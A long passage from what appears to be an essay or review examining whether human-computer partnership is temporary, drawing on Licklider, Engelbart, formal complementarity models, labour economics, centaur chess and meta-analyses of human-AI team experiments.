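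That argument makes people necessary for writing the program, but not for the thinking afterwards. Samuel had to program his computer to learn checkers, but it then played without his help and beat him. A program that plays by itself is a machine thinking alone in Licklider's sense, no matter who wrote it. Samuel could therefore have been right that every program originates with people, and Licklider could still have been right that the partnership would end with machines thinking alone.

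Samuel acknowledged one possible exception, an artificial brain complex enough to act independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. The *Fortune* article supports this with others' estimate that the parts would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But it also gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. At those prices, the cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion, or about $10.5 billion in total, roughly a hundred-millionth of the published figure. The real obstacle, as Samuel said, was that nobody knew how to connect the parts.

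Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still dismissed Wiener's fears, describing them in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* as an almost paranoid obsession that events had shown to be "largely unjustified". He was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, partly because Wiener thought they would always be far simpler than the brain. Wiener seems to have believed at first, like Bar-Hillel, that computers had limits, and to have become alarmed as he lost confidence in that belief.

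### Engelbart's open-ended augmentation

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote the report "Augmenting Human Intellect" in October 1962. He used "augmentation" to mean increasing a person's ability to understand a complex situation and solve the problems in it. The report sets no end point for augmentation and gives no date when machines will do the work by themselves.

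Part of the reason is how Engelbart thought augmentation works, which he explained again in a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963). In his view, people do complicated things by combining simpler abilities of their own with those of their tools, and improving one ability lets them reorganise the others. He imagined a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts with a sweep of a stylus. Its user would first assemble drafts faster. They would then try out more complicated trains of thought, because these had become easy to rearrange, and later keep special files that would once have been too much trouble. Engelbart thought this process of reorganisation had been going on since the first human brain appeared, and he wanted research to speed it up.

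Demand for augmentation had no obvious limit. Engelbart wrote that population and output were growing quickly, but the complexity of people's problems was growing even faster.

Engelbart assumed that a person would be in charge of the system because he had set out to improve a system consisting of a trained human being with tools. Whether machines might one day manage without that person was outside his subject, so his assumption is not a prediction that people will always be needed. His framework includes processes that tools carry out without human intervention, and nothing in it prevents these from multiplying until they cover the whole job.

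Engelbart's 1962 report, in a survey of related work, credits Licklider with the clearest general case for using the modern computer to help people think, and with coining the phrase "man-computer symbiosis", which Engelbart explained as close interaction for mutual benefit. The report does not mention Licklider's concession that machines would eventually think alone, or his figure of 15 years for the partnership, so a reader who knew his work only through this report would not have learned that he expected symbiosis to be temporary. The same survey mentions Good for his ideas about close cooperation between people and computers. Good's better-known paper on ultraintelligence appeared three years later.

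### Where Licklider stood

Licklider agreed with Simon, Good and Sutherland that machines would eventually think without people. But the research he called for in 1960 was close to what Bar-Hillel or Dreyfus might have recommended. Bar-Hillel wanted research on dividing a job between a person and a machine because he doubted that the machine would ever do all of it. Licklider expected that it eventually would, but he wanted much the same research because he thought it might take 15 years, or 500.

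Licklider's concession that machines would eventually think alone was therefore not unusual, and the expectation of a permanent partnership was rarer. Of the writers who discussed the question, only Samuel gave a reason why machines would always depend on people, and his reason covers programming rather than thinking. Bar-Hillel and Wiener described people doing a shrinking share of the work. Dreyfus limited his objections to digital computers and exempted machines unlike them. Minsky, who was usually among the optimists, told *Fortune* in 1964 that a computer able to hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, and that "if we loaf, we may never have it".

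Even so, these texts are thin evidence for what people in computing generally thought in 1960. Only those by Simon, Bar-Hillel, Wiener and Samuel date from that year. Good, Sutherland and Dreyfus published theirs in 1965, when interactive computing had begun to spread and the first big promises about artificial intelligence were already behind schedule. The writers also came from a small circle. Several worked or had worked at MIT, and Licklider knew some of them personally. People with strong views about the distant future are more likely to publish them, and magazine editors looking for a debate will seek out the extremes. Burck reported that researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" and that moderates took various positions in between, but he gave those positions much less space.

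Most people who worked with computers left no forecast. The Los Angeles symposium where Sutherland spoke had 768 registrations. In the paper after Sutherland's in Burgess, Walter Bauer, president of the company that helped sponsor the event, estimated that on-line computing was about 1 per cent of American computer use and would be nearly all of it within ten years. That growth would keep him busy whether or not the partnership eventually ended, and he may have been more typical of the audience than Sutherland was.

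Outside the profession, discussion of humans and machines was mostly about jobs and control. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, places Wiener's essay among widespread fears of automation and argues that, over the decade, people came to see feelings instead of intelligence as the essence of humanity. If Hong is right, many people who had never heard of symbiosis were also losing confidence that thinking would remain unique to humans.

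## The argument that partnership is temporary

Licklider did not argue at length that the partnership would end. He mentioned a few promising programs and then conceded the point. But his 1960 paper contains most of the parts of a fuller argument, which runs like this:

1. A person and a computer do better together than either does alone, because they are good at different things.
2. Computers improve quickly and people do not.
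3. Computers improve even at the things that people do better.
4. The differences that favour people therefore shrink until a person adds nothing.

Licklider stated the first premise outright when he wrote of "dissimilarity (and therefore potential supplementation)". He stated only half of the second, that the capabilities of computers were "increasing almost daily", and he meant this as a warning against generalising about them. He thought it might be equally hazardous to generalise about people, and he never wrote that human ability stands still. He called the third premise no more than "entirely possible", and only for most of the brain's functions.

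Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that partnership is temporary. A machine can be better than a person at every part of a job and still benefit from the person's help if the two make different mistakes.

### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a machine and a doctor each check the same 100 X-rays for fractures. The machine is right on 80 and the doctor on 70. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the machine is. They answer separately, and when they disagree, the doctor chooses between the two answers. The second column shows the same doctor with a better machine.

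| Cases out of 100 | Machine right in 80 | Machine right in 95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 56 | 66.5 |
| Only the machine right | 24 | 28.5 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 | 3.5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 1.5 |
| Disagreements | 38 | 32 |
| Share of disagreements the doctor must settle correctly to beat the machine | over 63% | over 89% |
| Best possible result for the team | 94 | 98.5 |

With the first machine, the two disagree in 38 cases, and the machine is right in 24 of them. The doctor must therefore choose correctly in more than 24 of the 38, or just over 63 per cent, for the team to beat the machine alone. A doctor who always chose correctly would add 14 cases. With the second machine the threshold rises to 89 per cent, and perfect choices would add only 3.5 cases. In general, if the machine is right with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*,

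threshold = *m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)], and greatest gain = *h*(1 − *m*).

The same condition is simpler to state in terms of the doctor's overrides of the machine's answers. Overriding a wrong answer gains a case and overriding a right one loses one, so the team beats the machine exactly when the overrides are right more often than wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* for any machine that is more accurate than its partner, as long as the team keeps every answer on which the two agree. The result holds even if the errors of the human and the machine are not independent.

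Being right in more than half of one's overrides gets harder as the machine improves. A doctor who overrode the machine in a random selection of their disagreements would be right 37 per cent of the time with the first machine and 11 per cent with the second. To do better, the doctor has to sense when the machine is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from reading X-rays. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which experts working with a much stronger machine fail to catch its particular errors.

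It is also not enough to know how reliable each partner usually is. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers partners who each report their confidence accurately. It proves that any rule for combining their judgments that is guaranteed to do no worse than the less accurate partner must essentially always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain. A better rule needs information about when each partner errs.

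### When the errors are not independent

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the doctor and the machine make errors independently. They may both misread the same blurred X-rays. If that cuts the cases only the doctor gets right from 14 to 6, the cases only the machine gets right fall from 24 to 16, because the difference must still be ten. The doctor can then add at most 6 cases and must settle 73 per cent of disagreements correctly. At the other extreme, a doctor who was right in all 20 cases the machine got wrong could bring the team to 100. Each of these two doctors is right in 70 cases, so accuracy alone does not show how useful a partner is.

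Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in checking AI systems. Groups of three people answered 62.5 per cent correctly, and an AI model answered 65.3 per cent correctly. If their errors had been independent, only the people would have been right on about 22 per cent of the questions. The actual figure was 12.7 per cent, so the people and the model shared many of their mistakes but far from all of them.

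People also have to compete with a second model, which can give a second opinion more cheaply. But Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. A human answer therefore added more new information than another model's answer did.

The calculation also treats the doctor's time as free and all mistakes as equally bad, although 3.5 cases in 100 become 35,000 in a million, and a few of those might be fatal. It limits the team to one of the two answers already given. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a team with several possible answers may settle on one that neither partner proposed at first. That is closer to formulative thinking, where nobody has a list of answers to choose from. The example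 therefore tests a narrow but measurable kind of partnership.

### What the person still knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest formal version of Licklider's argument. In its model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The AI can become more and more precise while the person stays the same, as the second premise requires.

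The result depends on how the person combines their own estimate with the AI's. A person who combines them perfectly, counting each shared clue only once, always does better than the AI alone, however good the AI becomes. More realistically, people take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects what they already knew. They count some evidence twice, and the resulting error eventually outweighs the benefit of their own clues.

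In Amin and colleagues' illustrations, the person starts with as much information as everyone had beforehand. By their formulas, with a 45 per cent overlap, such a partnership beats both the person alone and the AI alone until the AI is about 1.5 times as precise as the person. With a 67 per cent overlap, it is best only while the AI is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise. Above 75 per cent, it is never best. They conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

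If the evidence is combined well, the person becomes superfluous only when the machine has everything the person knows. A doctor may notice that a patient looks exhausted, which a machine cannot learn from the medical record. If the hospital installs a camera, the machine may notice it too. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant while machines draw on the same sources, but allow that new sensors could change it. Better sensors could therefore do more than better reasoning to end the partnership.

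### People who improve

The second premise seems too strong, because people learn from working with machines. Engelbart based his framework on the idea that better tools let people reorganise how they think. If the doctor in the example improves from 70 to 90 while the machine stays at 95, the threshold drops from 89 to 68 per cent, which makes the doctor a much more plausible partner. But the most the doctor can add rises only from 3.5 cases to 4.5, because the machine makes only five mistakes to correct.

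In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI to speed up learning by giving people realistic simulations to practise on and helping them find out quickly what they are good at. They think this could extend "the duration of human relevance". But they also expect firms to automate the routine work on which beginners used to learn, so that fewer people become experts able to check the machines.

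Experts who do check them face what Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When the doctor corrects an X-ray reading, engineers can use the correction to train the next machine. The 14 cases that the doctor could add are exactly the ones that would be most useful for training it. A partnership can therefore remove the difference between doctor and machine that made it worthwhile, and this may happen faster the better the doctor is at finding the machine's mistakes.

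*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* raises the more hopeful possibility that gains will last if AI becomes an internal part of a person's thinking. It would then be hard to tell the person's contributions from the AI's. But one could still compare the combined thinker with the machine working alone, and the argument that partnership is temporary is about that comparison.

Machines might also improve more slowly than the argument assumes. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to the economist Pascual Restrepo, notes that the yearly gain in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. But it also reports that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. So far, then, the slowdown in chips has not prolonged the partnership. Slower progress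 would only delay the partnership's end anyway, unless machines never gained some ability that people have.

### Comparative advantage

Simon's argument that comparative advantage keeps people employed beside faster computers holds only while machine time is scarce. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens as that scarcity eases, assuming that machines can do any work with enough computing power and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy and advancing science, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary.

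Suppose that machines specialised in designing power stations and people in building them. More computing power would produce more designs, but the number of builders would stay the same, so most of the designs would be useless. The economy would do better if machines helped with the building too. Comparative advantage therefore cannot reserve any bottleneck task for people alone, though they may continue to do it alongside machines.

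People in this economy still earn wages, because each hour they work saves some computing power. But Restrepo shows that total output changes from something like a product of human work and computing into a sum of the two. Suppose 100 people can each do the work of 10 units of computing, or 1,000 units together. If the economy also has 1,000 units of computing, the people supply half of the total. If it has a million, they supply about a tenth of one per cent.

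That change is a good economic description of the end of Licklider's interim. In a symbiosis, the person and the machine each make the other's work more valuable. When output is the sum of their separate contributions, neither has that effect. Restrepo extends the result to science, where the long-run growth of knowledge comes to depend on the growth of computing instead of the number of scientists. Scientists could still make discoveries, but their work would hardly affect the pace, and Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in "the AGI world".

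Thompson and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, which found that employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also argue that no amount of computing could replace athletes, since spectators care about human struggle and achievement. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people may continue to do physical bottleneck tasks for a long time, because moving and handling things takes far more computing than mathematics does. These are good reasons to expect people to have work, but jobs such as playing football or plumbing do not involve helping a machine to think.

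An objection closer to Licklider's subject is that he compared machines with individuals, while groups do most difficult work. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model an economy of coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. Because a product needs both skills, they measure competence by the harmonic mean, which a weak skill pulls down sharply. A coder or writer alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and so scores 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would beat each person but lose to the team.

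Yet a human team can be replaced well before AI matches its competence. In one scenario, Imas and colleagues gave a firm a mixture of people and AI agents, which cost about the same to employ, and raised the agents' skill level from 3. The firm had replaced its last human specialist by the time that level reached about 3.3. The agents were still much less competent than a balanced human team, but they coordinated better, so the firm could profitably run more of them together. In another scenario, people worked in separate, all-human firms, and all twelve specialists lost their jobs at once when all-AI firms became cheaper. The interim could apparently end gradually or abruptly, depending on how people and machines had organised the work.

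### Goals from people

Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years". He was less sure of this human role than the many people who would answer the argument by saying that goals, at least, must come from human beings.

The qualifier comes in Licklider's account of how the partners would divide their work, so "early years" most naturally means those of the partnership. He seems to have allowed that people might hand over some goal-setting before the interim ended. Oddly, he assigned forming hypotheses and judging results to people without any such condition. Writers today tend to reverse this. Catalini and colleagues expect machines to generate hypotheses and design experiments, and think the value of human participation will move to "the architecture of intent" and to verification.

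The objection is right about what people ultimately want, but supplying a goal does not make someone a partner in thought. A patient with a damaged hip decides whether walking without pain is worth the risk of an operation, but nobody would say that the patient and the surgeon worked out the operation together.

The case is stronger when people do not yet know what they want. The patient may discover only in conversation that climbing stairs matters more than freedom from pain, and the surgeon may then propose a different operation. Formulative thinking often involves this kind of discovery. A machine that could do the rest of the work might still need such conversations, but the person would mostly be reporting preferences, and many scientific problems, such as proving a known conjecture, require little of that.

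### Responsibility that people keep

People may also stay involved because somebody has to answer for the result. Catalini and colleagues imagine doctors and engineers who no longer do the work but check samples of it and stake their reputations on it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will lower the price of human work less where regulation requires human responsibility, where mistakes have serious consequences, or where buyers will pay for something a person made.

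A rule of this kind can keep a doctor involved after the doctor has stopped improving the diagnosis. Suppose the law requires a doctor to approve every reading by the machine that is right in 95 of 100 cases. If the doctor signs everything, 95 readings are correct. If the doctor reviews every disagreement with the machine and settles 80 per cent of them correctly, only about 92 are. Patients would be better off with the doctor who signs everything, at least while the machine works as expected.

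Besides any gain in accuracy, such a rule gives patients someone to question, appeal to and, if necessary, sue. A society may also reasonably decide that no machine should send a person to prison, however good its judgment. Neither reason requires the responsible person to contribute to the thinking. In Licklider's terms, a doctor whose only role is to sign is much closer to the operator of a semi-automatic system than to a partner in a symbiosis.

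Catalini and colleagues doubt that even this role is secure without deliberate support. Checking takes time, and a firm has reason to skip it when it costs more than the firm expects to lose from mistakes. They propose making firms pay for the harm that unchecked systems cause. How long the human role lasted would then depend much more on the willingness of courts and regulators to enforce that liability than on how well people think.

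### Three kinds of stability

A partnership can therefore last for different reasons. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a similar distinction to sort individual tasks by whether a person does them better, whether law or an institution requires a person, and whether they lose their value if AI does them. To judge how long a partnership can last, it helps to separate the person's effect on the result from the cost of employing that person.

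| Stability | Why the person stays | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The person improves the result | The person's changes do no more good than harm |
| Economic | The improvement is worth more than the person costs | The machine's remaining mistakes become too few, or too cheap, to justify the expense |
| Institutional | A law, a professional rule or a customer's preference keeps the person there | People change the rule or stop caring |

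A doctor can improve a machine's X-ray readings and still cost more than the improvement is worth. Suppose each reading takes $10 of the doctor's time and each corrected mistake is worth $100. One hundred readings then cost $1,000. With the machine that is right in 80 cases, a doctor who always chose correctly would add $1,400 of value, so the partnership would pay. With the better machine, the same doctor would add only $350, and the hospital would probably end the arrangement unless a rule prevented that. The doctor would also limit the team's speed. Even if a machine took over the 85 per cent of thinking time that Licklider spent preparing to think, the team could go no faster than its human member thinks.

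Licklider's forecast concerns technical stability. He predicted who would make "the main intellectual advances", not whether people would be worth their wages or whether the law would protect their positions. He worried about the cost of the machine, which is nearly the opposite of the hospital's problem. If machines did all the thinking, a law requiring a human signature on every scientific paper would not prolong his interim.

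His forecast is also weaker than the argument's conclusion, because machines could dominate thinking even if people still added something. The machine that is right in 95 cases dominates the reading of X-rays even if an exceptionally perceptive doctor could add three correct readings. The argument does support this weaker claim, because the person's gain can't exceed the number of mistakes the machine still makes. It supports the claim best for questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. When nobody has yet worked out what the question is, there are no mistakes to count, and a person might contribute a great deal by noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question.

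## Chess and controlled experiments on human-machine teams

Chess comes closer than any other field to showing a human-computer partnership from beginning to end. Every game has a clear result, players record their moves, and for some years people using computers entered the same tournaments as computers playing alone. Experiments on people working with AI cover many more kinds of work, but each one shows the partnership at only one point in time.

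### Advanced Chess

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then wondered what a player and a computer could do as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled wanting to combine the best of both to reach the highest level of chess ever played. He had noticed that computers tend to be good at what people do badly, and vice versa, which was also why Licklider expected symbiosis to work.

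Kasparov called the new game Advanced Chess and first played it in León, Spain, in June 1998. He played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each man had an hour per game and a PC running the chess program Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, the short forcing sequences in which most blunders happen. Using the computer to guard against blunders let the players concentrate on strategy, though they had little time to consult it.

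Licklider had imagined much the same division of labour, with the computer checking and the person planning. But both players had a computer, so the match could not show whether a grandmaster with Fritz played better than Fritz alone.

### The amateurs of 2005

In 2005, the online server Playchess made that comparison possible by holding a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, one of the favourites, had two entries, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both were eliminated before the quarter-finals. One engine (a program that chooses chess moves) got further without human help, but a grandmaster with a lesser machine "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

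The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong colleague of his own, by 2½–1½. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave the amateurs' ratings as 1685 and 1398 and noted that some of their opponents were 1,000 points stronger. On the Elo scale, which chess uses for ratings, a player who is *D* points weaker than an opponent should average

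1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

points a game. For a gap of 1,000 points, that is about three points in a thousand games.

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually started with three or fewer candidate moves, chosen from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones on several engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had prepared their openings thoroughly and knew how each engine evaluated different kinds of position.

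The third game of the final, the only one not drawn, shows what this involved. Stephen had tried the opening in hundreds of games on the server and had found the pair's sixteenth move in a recent correspondence game. At move 23, almost every engine recommended a small pawn move. The pair moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen to advance his centre pawns. Dobrov resigned 35 moves later.

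Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat a strong computer, and even strong players whose process was worse. But the winners, though weak at unaided chess, were very good at judging when to trust which engine, which is the skill a person most needs when their partner is the stronger player. The result is also thin evidence for a general rule, since a single decisive game settled the final.

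Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made a broader comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments in this series, held between 2005 and 2008, with about as many by engines alone from the same years. He checked all the moves with Stockfish 4, a much newer engine. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed with Stockfish most often. But when he ranked the performances by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the engines.

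Average error is probably the better measure of strength, because a team can often choose the same moves as Stockfish and still make a few terrible ones. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams, though, because the engines that did best on average error had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. The teams' advantage over engines in those years was therefore probably real, but smaller than the story of the two amateurs suggests.

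### A shrinking lead

By 2014 the advantage was harder to find. Thirty entrants played one another in the Freestyle Battle, an online tournament held from February to April. Most played as "centaurs", the chess term for human-computer teams, but entrants could let an engine play alone in any round. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between centaurs and unaided engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53½ to 42½.

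They had also played White, which moves first, in 54 of those games. Weighting both colours equally lowers their score from 55.7 to 54.4 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. If the two sides had been equally strong, a split of the decisive games at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would occur about one time in ten.

The best unaided engine, a privately developed program called Cryptic that ran on unusually powerful hardware, did better than this average. It played 30 of the 96 games and scored exactly half the points. The centaurs scored 58 per cent against the other engines, so their entire lead came from those games. Some of it may have reflected better hardware or opening preparation.

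Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought people could still help by managing the clock, looking harder at critical lines, comparing programs and choosing between moves that an engine rated equally. But they also made clerical errors and used up time that an engine would have spent calculating. In one game Erdogan Günes, playing Black, spent three and a half minutes on a move and missed a winning queen check because he trusted engines that rated the position as a draw. When testers later gave Stockfish the position, it found the check in three minutes, while another leading engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to rank it first. A better human partner might have insisted on looking further, but a faster computer might also have found the move.

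A centaur team still won the event. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists Anson Williams and his helpers first, with 20½ points from 29 games. In 2017 an engine won a similar tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, and the best centaur came third. Late that year, Google's sister company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. Engines based on neural networks soon became available to everyone.

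The economist Tyler Cowen had once held up freestyle chess as a model for future work. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), he recalled that the person's main contribution had usually been to decide which program to follow when two disagreed. Engines then became too strong for that to help. Later, engines built on quite different principles made the choice worthwhile again, but a program made that choice instead of a person.

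Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, put the strength of today's engines at about 3600 Elo. The best human players are rated in the 2800s. Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so the two scales may not match exactly, but at face value a player rated 2850 would score about one point in 76 games against such an engine. A player that much weaker could in principle still help an engine by knowing about its particular mistakes, but those mistakes have become very hard to find.

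### Correspondence chess with engines

People still play with engines at the highest level in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and the international federation's rules allow any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in October 2022, described how engines changed the game. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses, and as late as 1996 Edwards won a North American event with nine more wins than losses. He won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. According to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, no one in that final won or lost more than two games except the last-placed player.

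Edwards gave examples of what he used to add. In one game, a standard opening book recommended castling at move 21, and the engines of the time also recommended it because it left White a pawn ahead. But the extra pawn was worthless, since Black could set up a blockade and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, which White could win, though proving it required looking further ahead than the engines could search. He found such ideas through research, often before the game started.

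In the world final, Edwards tried something similar against Sergey Osipov. He planned to manoeuvre behind a fixed wall of pawns until Osipov had to advance one of his own pawns to a bad square. The first part of the plan took dozens of moves. Edwards believed he could force the rest of it, but that would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was still drawn. He thought such long manoeuvres might be the main hope left for human players.

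The current final, which began in December 2024, suggests that even this hope is fading. By August 2026, 54 per cent of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The unfinished games may include some wins, since players who think they are winning have a reason to play on.

The players could be contributing something even in a long run of draws. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, then an engine that rarely errs gives its opponent no way to turn a good idea into a win. Human help could therefore improve the moves a little without ever changing a result, though such help has little value to a partnership that exists to win games.

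People still enter the championship, and Tani counted nearly 23 per cent more entries for its preliminary stage than in 2025. Entrants evidently enjoy it, and the federation runs its tournaments for people, so the partnership continues for institutional reasons although most of the technical reason for it has gone.

### How long the interim lasted in chess

The length of the interim in chess depends on which events count as its beginning and end. The 1998 León match is a natural start because it brought the partnership to top-level chess. A stricter choice is 2005, when teams first beat leading engines in a major tournament. The end could be 2014, when centaurs last led unaided engines in a large event; 2017, when an engine won such an event; or 2022, when Edwards won a title that he thought had become almost impossible to win by skill.

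| Start | Ended in 2014 | Ended in 2017 | Ended in 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1998 | 16 years | 19 years | 24 years |
| 2005 | 9 years | 12 years | 17 years |

The interim in chess seems most likely to have lasted 10 to 20 years. Licklider's figure of 15 years falls in the middle of that range by coincidence, because he was estimating when machines could do military thinking and could not have known when computers would become useful to grandmasters.

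The estimate is uncertain mainly because few people ran the necessary test: regular matches between the best teams and the best engines on equal hardware. Tournament organisers wanted a good contest rather than a controlled experiment. The 2014 figures mix strong and weak engines, and the 2017 result comes from one tournament. Fast and slow chess may also have changed at different times, because a person with several days for each move could do research that a freestyle player had no time for.

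The order of events is clearer than the dates. Deep Blue beat Kasparov a year before the León match, and Kasparov thought that by 2004 computers had become too strong for matches against people to be interesting. Yet human-machine teams kept an advantage over engines for some years after that. Most of the interim in chess therefore came after machines had become better players than people.

People have disagreed for years about whether chess is a guide to anything else. In 2016 Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, spoke of "centaur warfighting", borrowing the idea from chess. The writer Gwern Branwen drew the opposite lesson. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports his prediction that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. A reader objected that you can't generalise so easily from games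 with a limited set of moves and no hidden information. Branwen replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have been telling everyone to generalise from them.

That is a fair reply to people who used centaurs to argue that human partners would always be needed, but it does not make the ten-year figure any more reliable outside chess. The rules of chess never change, both players see the whole board, and the result shows clearly who did better. An engine can therefore play millions of games against itself and learn from each one. A doctor or a military commander cannot practice on that scale, and often learns late, or never, whether a decision was right.

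The goal of chess is also given in advance, so the game has little room for the formulative thinking that Licklider most wanted computers to help with. Players do a little of it when they choose an opening, because they are deciding what kind of problem to set a particular opponent. Edwards chose his opening against Osipov partly because Osipov had handled it inaccurately before. But that choice is still about how to win, and an engine with a database of the opponent's games could make it too.

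### People with AI against the better of the two

Outside games, the largest body of evidence comes from experiments that measure a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports 370 comparisons from them as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points from the average, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

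On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average conceals a large split. Where the person was better alone, the combination beat both partners, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for three different tasks, with an equally accurate AI in each. Two of the tasks show the contrast:

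| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would have reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the birds and 88 per cent on the hotel reviews. The bird-watchers achieved most of the possible gain. The people reading hotel reviews could also have improved a lot, but they could not tell when to keep their own answer over the AI's, and on their own they were barely better than chance at the task.

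The results also depended on the kind of task. In deciding tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. In creating tasks, where people wrote or made something open-ended, the combinations did better by 0.19. That gain could easily be chance, since there were only 34 comparisons and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute it to creating tasks usually mixing parts that need insight with routine filling-in, which lets the partners divide the work. In most of the deciding tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

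These experiments tested older AI systems, most of which sorted cases or made predictions. The last of the papers was published only months after ChatGPT's release. Better AI might since have made people more useful as partners, because they could talk with it, or less useful, because it could do more without their help.

### The same test with generative AI

The researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They gave most of the work to AI agents, which searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers seeded the search partly from earlier reviews of education, software engineering, creativity, office work and clinical medicine. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

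People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20. The intervals for the two analyses overlap heavily and the analyses cover different tasks, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence of a trend.

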